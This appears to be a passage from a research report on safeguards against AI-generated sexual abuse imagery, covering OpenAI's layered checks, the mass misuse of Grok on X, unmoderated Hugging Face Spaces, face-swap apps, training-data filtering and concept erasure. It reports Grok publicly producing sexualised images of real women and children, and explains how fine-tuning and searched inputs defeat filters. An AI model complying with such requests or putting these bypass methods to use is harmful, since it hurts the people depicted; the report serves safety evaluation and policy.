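Some companies that run hosted services already publish some data on how well their safeguards work. OpenAI, for example, has measured how often abusive requests get past its safeguards, and the rates are low. But hosting a model only allows a company to install safeguards, and some companies have done little to install them. The mass misuse of xAI's Grok is the largest known example.

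### The layers of a hosted defence

A hosted service can require users to open an account. Even simple registration lets the company recognise someone who keeps breaking its rules, and a payment card or proof of age ties the account more closely to a real person.

The next layers are automatic checks on requests, uploads and finished pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that screens the request and a separate AI model that then checks everything entering or leaving the image generator. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also lists a check that analyzes the request and the uploaded picture together. This matters for NCII because a holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothes can each look harmless alone.

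OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. It ran them in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws:

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated in the test | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of those, how many the request check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
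| How many the picture check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| How many at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| How many both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The checks caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but the model produced far fewer of them, because OpenAI trained it to turn bad requests into harmless images. In both modes, forbidden pictures that both checks missed made up less than 1% of all pictures.

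The second check helped because its mistakes overlapped with the first's only a little more than chance would predict. If the two had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI published separate results for sexual content. The better of its two new models showed the user a forbidden picture in response to 0.52% of the test requests, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that the difference is not statistically significant, so the improvement may be due to chance. The percentages would fit a test of 193 requests in which one got through with the new model and four with Images 2.0.

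OpenAI's service blocked 89% of the sexual requests and answered 10% with a harmless picture. It answered 88% of the hateful requests with a harmless picture. OpenAI therefore relies on blocking much more for sexual content than for hateful content. Someone running a downloaded copy of the model could remove those blocks.

Even a failure rate of 0.52% matters for a company whose customers make 4 billion pictures a week. If one request in 100,000 sought an abusive sexual image, about 200 such requests would succeed each week. A persistent user who made 100 different attempts, each with a 0.52% chance of success, would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can prevent this by suspending the account after the first few attempts. OpenAI says it sometimes suspends accounts for repeated misuse, but it says this about biological threats, not sexual images.

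OpenAI wrote the test requests itself and used an AI model to judge the results. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas abusers change their wording when a request fails. The figures are good evidence that layered checks can work, but they don't show how often determined people get past them.

Finally, a company can report offenders to the authorities or sue them. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that put the responsibility on the company. The developer of a downloaded model would rarely have the records to bring such a case.

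### What Grok allowed

Grok is a chatbot with its own public account on the social network X. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), all X users gained access to Grok's image generation and editing features in December 2025. Anyone could reply to another person's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the altered picture then appeared publicly in the same conversation.

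To make and spread NCII, an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok combined all these steps into one public request.

Use of Grok's image feature surged after December 31, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children.

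### Counting the images

Researchers could measure the abuse because Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics (2026), a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, collected 20,000 of its images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), she counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. TechSpot reported that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them.

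Two larger estimates followed. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and people checked a selection of the results. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also used AI to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, and counted 12,995 as sexualised. It scaled this up to all 4.6 million images from the period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

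The Center's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it could include pictures of invented people or pictures that users requested of themselves. The number of non-consensual images was therefore probably lower than 3 million, though still very large.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, because the Center applied the same broad test to them. Even so, a hosted service with working checks on uploads and outputs should have stopped nearly all of them.

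### What xAI changed

By January 3, Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The first major restriction came on January 8, when X limited image requests to paying users. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Kotaku reported that people who didn't pay could still use an edit button on X, and they could also still generate pictures in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

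The paywall reduced the abuse. The Gentle Light, a news summary site, cites a later count by Oh of roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour, which is 78% below her earlier figure but still about 36,000 a day.

On January 14, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users. X said that no one could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

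Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of the misuse that remained. From February 19 to March 27, they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times, and collected about 2 million conversations. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user seemed to request a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. After human checks, the researchers estimated the true number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations analysed.

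The fall from the Center's 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They also could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations. If X had removed some of those for being abusive, the true share would be higher. But the 3% rate, measured more than a month after the January restrictions, shows that xAI had not fixed the problem, even on the public part of its service.

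Many of the successful requests were for small changes. About 60% were for more revealing clothes and 42% were for removing clothing or increasing nudity, with some requests in both groups. A filter that checks each message separately may miss a series of small edits that together sexualise someone, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, nearly as many as celebrities.

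In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised people even when the user said those people had not consented.

### What regulators did

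Regulators acted quickly at first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on January 26. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

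Final decisions have taken much longer. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X, the social network, under investigation. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) warns of fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional finding. The European case was also unresolved on December 3, the day after the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect.

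In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that European law already required X to prevent much of this. X had published three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If those reports are accurate, the company had the technical means to supervise its model but very few staff to do it.

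In November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Rankin reports Virginia's attorney general's allegation that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. However, an abuser who typed a request into a public feature did not have to get around any safeguards. The courts have not yet ruled.

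### Open models on Hugging Face Spaces

Responsibility is more divided when a company hosts other people's applications. Hugging Face's Spaces are small web apps, mostly built by users, that let anyone run a model in a browser. Many run open models on hosted servers, so their developers could add the same kinds of checks that OpenAI uses.

*Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), found almost no safeguards against misuse in the image and video apps hosted on Hugging Face, which are called Spaces. In June 2026, they collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked requests or uploaded pictures. This method could miss protections outside a Space's own code, such as a model trained by its developer to refuse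 some requests.

The researchers therefore also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single, plainly worded request to undress her, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but they include the ones a visitor would be most likely to find.

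To learn what people wanted from these tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image editors on the site for a week. The editors recorded each request but returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, with the following results:

- About 73% were sexual, or roughly 790 requests.
- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.
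- About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, targeted a child.
- Only 3.6% concerned a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their editors as sexual. But it could be too high as an estimate of ordinary use, because someone who receives an error message may reword the request and try again, and each version could count separately. The researchers recorded no account details, so they cannot say how many people sent the requests, and they do not know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The results are strong evidence of demand for nudification on general-purpose editors, but weaker evidence of how many users want it.

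Hugging Face's rules prohibit this use. Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how it reviews Spaces and how many it had removed, in a letter dated two days after the audit appeared (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She gave it until August 20 to reply. According to her letter, Hugging Face reportedly responded to the audit by acknowledging a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use. It said it was working on the problem but could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site.

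Each app on Hugging Face Spaces runs code that its author wrote, so requests and pictures may not pass through a common point where Hugging Face could install a filter. But the company could find the most dangerous apps without reading every request. It could test popular image editors with synthetic pictures, and either require their authors to add a filter or suspend the editors that comply with abusive requests.

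AI Forensics soon showed that much of this testing could be automated. An August 5 update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether an app can produce NCII. The group ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A company that hosts such apps can therefore look for the problem without waiting for victims or journalists to report it.

### Face-swap apps

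Many mobile apps that look harmless have the same weakness. Face-swap apps put one person's face on another person's body, usually for jokes, but an abuser can choose a nude body. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) found 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores. The researchers excluded 265, mainly because the apps had disappeared, did not work or would not combine two pictures the user chose.

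The researchers tested the other 155 apps by hand, using AI-generated faces and nude bodies of both sexes with lighter and darker skin. In 70% of the apps, no technical safeguard prevented the face swap. The rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. The researchers behaved like ordinary users and did not try to defeat any protections, so some of the remaining 30% might also fail against a determined abuser.

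A basic nudity check on uploaded pictures would have stopped most of these swaps, so the result is harder to excuse than an occasional failure in OpenAI's tests, where people deliberately wrote difficult requests. None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, so Apple and Google would miss them if they looked only at advertising. Daffalla and colleagues want app stores and lawmakers to require safety filters in all such apps. The 70% figure is a share of apps and doesn't account for how many people use each one, and a few very popular apps could matter more than dozens of obscure ones.

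### How quickly a fault can be corrected

The main advantage of hosting is that a company can correct a fault for everyone at once. X restricted Grok eight days after the surge began and imposed broader limits after two weeks. Users did not have to install anything, and abusers could not keep the earlier version. xAI could have acted within hours by switching off image editing until it had a better filter.

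A developer of published weights can release a corrected model as quickly as a hosted service can, but cannot make anyone use it. The correction to LAION-5B took eight months and did not change the models already trained on the original dataset. The comparison is imperfect because cleaning a dataset takes longer than installing a filter. But even an immediate correction would have reached only the people who wanted it, and those who value a model's ability to produce abusive images have the least reason to replace it.

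Central control can also spread a harmful feature faster. When X gave Grok's editing feature to all its users, millions of people gained an easy way to make non-consensual intimate images without downloading anything. An open-weight model usually reaches unskilled users only after someone has built an app around it.

How soon a company fixes a fault also depends on how soon somebody notices it. Grok's images were public, so outsiders had evidence within days. Most hosted services return images privately, so a bad filter could go unnoticed for months unless the company or an independent tester checks it. Regular outside testing and a deadline for fixing what testers find would therefore be useful norms for hosted services. A similar deadline for open-weight models could cover new downloads but not copies people have already downloaded.

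## What filtering the training data achieves

Training-data filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay in place after people download a model. Users can switch off a separate filter, but they can only fill a gap in what the model has learned by training it further.

### How filters find images

The most precise method is hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file that identifies it like a fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a developer can check billions of pictures without anyone looking at them. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays much the same when someone resizes a picture, so it can also find resized copies. Neither kind can find an abuse image that nobody has reported.

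Classifiers can find new images because they analyze the content. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the LAION-5B dataset, gave each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. A developer chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. Describing a later, cleaned version, LAION (2024) reports that a threshold of 0.45 removed most explicit pictures, and that this version left out 176 million of the original 5.8 billion links, or 3%. A lower threshold catches more pornography but also removes more beach photographs and paintings of nudes.

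Developers can also search captions for suspicious words. This is cheap, but it works only if whoever posted the picture described it honestly.

### Why removing abuse images is not enough

An image model trained on many pictures of astronauts and many of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Thorn's warning that a model may combine children with adult sexual content is based on the same ability.

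To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two ingredients. It could also remove all images of people. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model whose developers did so and then could not get it to produce a person at all, a limitation few retailers or illustrators would want.

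In practice, developers therefore have to choose between removing images of children and removing sexual images. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users in 2022 that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI removed the explicit images, which can also give adults some protection from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

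### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures on the web, with their captions, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures from the original sites. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, began to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the linked pictures.

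*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Thiel about how he searched the dataset for child abuse images without downloading or viewing them. He sent the links that seemed most likely to lead to them to PhotoDNA and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which was allowed to examine them. He then searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and checked those too. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones that outside organisations verified. LAION puts the number of links at 1,008.

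LAION had tried to keep child abuse images out of the dataset using keywords and its own classifier. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal term that people who post abuse images are unlikely to put in a caption. He thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-protection organisation while building the dataset.

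LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and checked it against 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. It also removed links to ordinary photographs of children that Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, had reported. The group had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, and warned that training on photographs of real children helps models produce convincing likenesses of any child (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

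Publishing the corrected list could have given people a directory of abuse images, because anyone could have compared it with the old list to see exactly which links were gone. To hide the illegal links, LAION also removed about 65 million others with suspicious captions and very high scores.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to images its partners already knew about. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss altered copies, and no list includes unreported images. Thiel found that about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, so developers who downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on abuse images he could not examine. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

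Even 5,000 abuse images would be fewer than one in a million of the images in the dataset. Each is evidence of a crime against a child, and hash matching removes almost nothing of value, so developers have no good excuse for skipping it. But because there were so few, Stable Diffusion's ability to produce CSAM seems to have come mainly from combining images of children with adult sexual images. Thiel attributes it to all three kinds of image together, and no experiment has separated their effects. He initially hoped that removing the abuse images would solve the problem, but by the end of the project he was convinced that datasets needed much larger changes.

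### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI made one such change in November 2022, when it removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues treat this as the main success story for filtering. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion, and compared the number tagged as explicit with the number that were not. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

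| Generation | Explicit images in training data | Explicit derivatives | Ratio | Other derivatives | Explicit share of all derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August 2022) | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x (November 2022) | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 | 17% |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 | 41% |

The ratio divides explicit derivatives by non-explicit ones, so 0.49 means that about a third of all derivatives were explicit, not half.

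There were 99.5% fewer explicit derivatives of 2.x than of 1.x, a roughly 200-fold difference. But there were also 98.8% fewer other derivatives, an 81-fold difference. Most of the fall therefore happened because hardly anyone built on 2.x for any purpose. The rest comes from the ratio of explicit to other derivatives, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a factor of 2.45. If people had adapted 2.x for explicit content in the same proportion as 1.x, Civitai would have had about 456 explicit derivatives of it instead of 186.

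The difference in pictures was even larger. Three explicit search terms returned 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues give no comparable count of ordinary pictures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the models' popularity.

SDXL is weaker evidence than it looks because Stability AI's technical report does not say that the company went back to training on explicit images, as Kamachee and colleagues believe it did. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the original models instead of derivatives and found that filtering made 2.1 less likely than 1.5 to produce explicit pictures on request, though 2.1 still produced some. SDXL was safer than both, yet it had about 100 times as many explicit derivatives on Civitai as 2.x. An original model's behaviour is therefore a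 poor guide to what people will do with it once they can fine-tune it.

### The other changes in version 2

Besides changing the training data, Stability AI replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one developed by LAION, which affected which people the model could depict. Mostaque explained that OpenAI's encoder had learned about many celebrities and artists, while LAION's had not. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that version 2.0 made it harder to generate pictures of celebrities and no longer imitated particular artists on request.

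The model's weaker ability to depict celebrities would have reduced non-consensual intimate imagery of famous women even without filtering. Its lost ability to imitate artists' styles would have driven away illustrators who had no interest in explicit content. Both changes make it harder to attribute the low numbers on Civitai to the filter.

Users also disliked the filter. *EVALALIGN* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate image models, gives the filter's threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1, which is very strict. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a threshold of 0.98, which removed only pictures that the classifier was almost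 certain were unsafe.

Kamachee and colleagues' figures for 2.x combine two versions with different filters, so the 186 explicit derivatives do not show the effect of a single filter. Loosening the filter did not make 2.x popular. By then people had built many add-ons for 1.x, and they had little reason to start again with a model that lacked what some of them valued most.

Many users were openly hostile to the filtering. The Decoder reports accusations of censorship and plans for a crowdfunding campaign to build unrestricted models. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate explicit content. Mostaque told critics they could add such content through fine-tuning, which was true and showed how limited the filtering's protection was.

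Offenders could keep using the older model after Stability AI released 2.0. According to a Thorn case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published two years after that release, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark web communities. Filtering the training data for 2.0 therefore probably prevented few abusive images. Stability AI might have prevented many more by filtering the data for the first version, before an unfiltered model of similar quality existed.

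### A test with a harmless stand-in

The Civitai figures show what people chose to do, which depends on fashion and on the available alternatives. Creţu and colleagues instead measured how hard it is to make a filtered model produce what its developer tried to remove. They removed pictures of children from the training data, as Thorn recommends for datasets that contain adult sexual content. Testing for CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, since these also require the model to combine a child with something else.

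Researchers tested more than 20 automated ways to detect children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9% of the pictures that showed children. In a dataset of two billion pictures, 7% of which show children, this detector would miss about 8.5 million of the 140 million pictures of children.

The detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no children. When Creţu and colleagues used it on a dataset of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27% of them. They estimated that about three-quarters of the removed pictures did not show a child.

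Checking two billion pictures at the detector's speed of 0.17 seconds each would take one processor almost 11 years. A company with 1,000 processors could finish in four days, but a university group might not be able to afford that many.

Creţu and colleagues then trained small image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and asked people to judge the images. With the filtered models, at most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of getting a child wearing glasses. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the research centre where Creţu works, Koltermann (2026) puts the extra effort at up to about 10 attempts. Filtering did change what the models learned, since the children in the images looked at least six years older on average.

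Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, one model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts. Filtering also made no significant difference when they taught a model to depict a particular child.

Better detectors would not solve this problem. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No written prompt produced the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses.

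The models in these experiments were much smaller than commercial ones, and a child wearing glasses is a simpler subject than CSAM. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at commercial scale, because filters would miss more pictures of children and larger models combine subjects better. That is plausible but untested. They also did not test Stability AI's approach, which was to remove sexual images.

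*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on data with no unsafe pictures still produced some, at a rate that reached 23.1% for a model trained on real images. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures then raised the rate in every version tested. An illustrator who fine-tunes a filtered model on her own harmless drawings could therefore unintentionally make it produce more unsafe pictures.

### Attempts, time and altered weights

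Creţu and colleagues also provide a way to measure how much effort a safeguard demands. If each attempt has a chance r of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Let Q be the number of attempts needed for this to reach 95%. If r is 0.2, Q is 14. If a better filter cuts r to 0.02, Q rises to 149. The total time is then

t₁ + t₂ × Q,

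where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model and t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one picture.

Most users of a hosted service cannot alter the model, so t₁ is zero and only Q matters. At 10 seconds a picture, 14 attempts take a little over two minutes and 149 take about 25. Neither wait would stop a patient abuser, but the company can also count failed attempts. If it suspends an account after five failures, the abuser's chance of success is 67% when r is 0.2 and only 10% when r is 0.02. Filtering the data makes account suspensions much more effective. An abuser with many accounts could still get through, and these figures assume that attempts are independent, whereas a real abuser would learn from each failure.

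Someone who has the weights can either make more attempts or alter the model. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning took 16 minutes. If three attempts are then enough, the total is 16.5 minutes. With a far better filter that cut r to 0.0001, an abuser using a hosted service would need about 30,000 attempts, or 83 hours without a break. With downloaded weights, the total would still be 16.5 minutes, because fine-tuning bypasses the filter however good it is.

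To protect an open-weight model, a developer therefore has to increase t₁. Creţu and colleagues suggest aiming for a model that takes about as much effort to adapt for abuse as to train from scratch. Even then, once someone uploaded an altered copy, t₁ for everyone else would be the time it takes to download it.

### Costs to ordinary users

Filtering can also make a model worse at lawful tasks. The strict filter on Stable Diffusion 2.0 made it worse than version 1.5 at depicting people, although Stability AI says the new dataset improved pictures of buildings, interiors and landscapes.

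Removing images of children from the training data makes a model less useful to anyone who illustrates schoolbooks or advertises prams. Creţu and colleagues also found less obvious side effects. When asked for a mother, filtered models produced older-looking women than unfiltered models did. Those trained on one of the datasets also had more trouble depicting playgrounds, and their pictures of women looked more like paintings than photographs. A more selective detector avoided some of these problems but created others.

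General measures of quality can miss such effects. Creţu and colleagues used a standard one and found a significant change in only two of their comparisons. *No Safe Dose* reports no systematic loss of quality from filtering, but one of its main comparisons was with data in which only 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, so a filter had little to remove. The damage probably depends more on how many harmless pictures the filter removes by mistake than on whether a developer filters at all. Developers should therefore check quality for specific subjects, such as mothers, patients and swimmers, as well as average quality.

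A runtime safeguard can do more than filtering. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) describes a way to steer a model away from inappropriate content while it generates a picture. In tests, adding this steering to the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked better than the filtering in 2.0 alone, and using both worked best. The tests included kinds of inappropriate content that Stability AI had not tried to filter, which put 2.0 at a disadvantage. The method suits hosted services, but people who download a model can leave the steering out.

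### Casual users and determined abusers

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that filtering substantially raises the barriers to misuse, while Creţu and colleagues conclude that it gives open-weight models no protection. Their conclusions differ partly because the Civitai figures reflect the choices of thousands of users, most of whom took whichever model was easiest, whereas Creţu and colleagues tested what someone willing to retrain a model could do.

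Their results still raise doubts about how well filtering stops casual users, since almost anyone can make 12 attempts. But their detector left about 6% of the pictures of children in the data, and they counted a picture as a success if a judge was even slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. Stability AI used a much stricter filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and people who wanted explicit pictures complained that its output was poor. A strict filter on sexual images may therefore deter casual users more than Creţu and colleagues' results suggest, though it may also be worse for everyone else.

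Filtering also gives some protection against people who can neither fine-tune a model nor find an altered copy, so "no protection" is too strong in their case. But it is a fair description for organised offenders, who share both models and instructions.

A fairer test would compare two equally popular models that differ only in their training data. Developers are unlikely to release an unfiltered model just for an experiment, but researchers could train such a pair privately and measure how long it takes to adapt each one to produce a harmless stand-in for the filtered content.

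The evidence is good enough to expect every developer to filter its training data. Matching known abuse images takes few resources. Removing sexual images is also reasonable for a general-purpose model, provided the filter does not discard too many ordinary pictures of people. But regulators learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. Alibaba reported in a single sentence, without details, that it had filtered explicit content out of the data for its Wan video models, and people later used Wan to make most of the explicit AI videos on Civitai. Regulators would learn much more if developers reported which images they removed, what share the filter missed in a sample checked by hand, and how long testers took to restore the missing ability.

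## What suppression after training achieves

A developer that finds an unwanted ability in a finished model may not be able to afford to retrain it on filtered data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Post-training suppression, which trains a finished model to stop producing a particular concept such as nudity, is much cheaper. That paper's method needs only 1,000 small adjustments to the weights and no new pictures. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes that suppression also changes the weights themselves, so users can't simply switch it off as they could a separate filter.

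### How suppression works

A diffusion model uses the caption to help it estimate the noise in a picture. To suppress a concept c, Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, f*, and train a second copy, f. For a noisy picture zₜ at noise level t, the frozen model makes one estimate with the caption c and another with an empty caption, ∅. The difference between the two is the effect of the caption. The training target for f is

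g = f*(zₜ, t, ∅) − η[f*(zₜ, t, c) − f*(zₜ, t, ∅)],

where η sets the strength of the suppression. If η is 0, the target is the neutral estimate, so the model learns to treat the concept's name as if the user had typed nothing. A higher η pushes the model past neutral, away from the concept. For example, if one number in the estimate is 0.5 with the empty caption and 0.8 with c, its target is 0.5 when η is 0 and 0.2 when η is 1.

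Training on this target alone could damage the model's other abilities. Later methods often add a second term for concepts k that the developer wants to keep, which gives a loss such as

L = ‖f(zₜ, t, c) − g‖² + λ‖f(zₜ, t, k) − f*(zₜ, t, k)‖².

The first term falls as the output for c approaches the target, and the second stays low if the output for k still matches the original model's. A larger λ gives more weight to preserving the output for k.

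Gandikota and colleagues instead protect the model's other abilities by choosing which layers to change. To remove an artist's style, they adjust only the layers that process the caption. To remove nudity, they adjust the other layers, because a model can produce nudity even when the user hasn't requested it.

Suppression seems to work less well on newer models. In a common test, researchers give a model 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and count the detections by a nudity detector. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 15 to 23 after recent suppression methods, a fall of at least 96%. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) compares six methods that change the weights of FLUX, which reduced detections from 460 to between 126 and 375, or by 18 to 73%. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested a method designed for newer models on FLUX.1 [dev],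 and the number of failures in 4,000 pictures fell from 1,554 to 1,002, or by 36%. The prompts and detectors differed between studies, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. A method's success on an older model may not carry over to a newer one, so a developer should report results for the model it is releasing.

### Whether the ability is gone

A model can stop responding to a concept's name without losing the ability to depict it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven suppression methods on ordinary objects and art styles. With every method, the suppressed concept appeared in less than 5% of pictures when requested by name. When a program searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, it returned in 71% of pictures with the weakest method, but in less than 1% with the strongest.

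The more thorough methods did more damage to the models' ability to depict unrelated concepts. Models treated with the three methods that best resisted the search depicted those concepts recognisably in 52 to 60% of pictures, compared with 70 to 75% for the other four methods. A developer that wants to sell a useful model therefore has a reason to choose a less thorough method.

One of the three could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. Nudification also starts from a supplied picture, so a test that uses only text prompts could miss the ability that matters most for NCII.

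### The FLUX.2 evaluation

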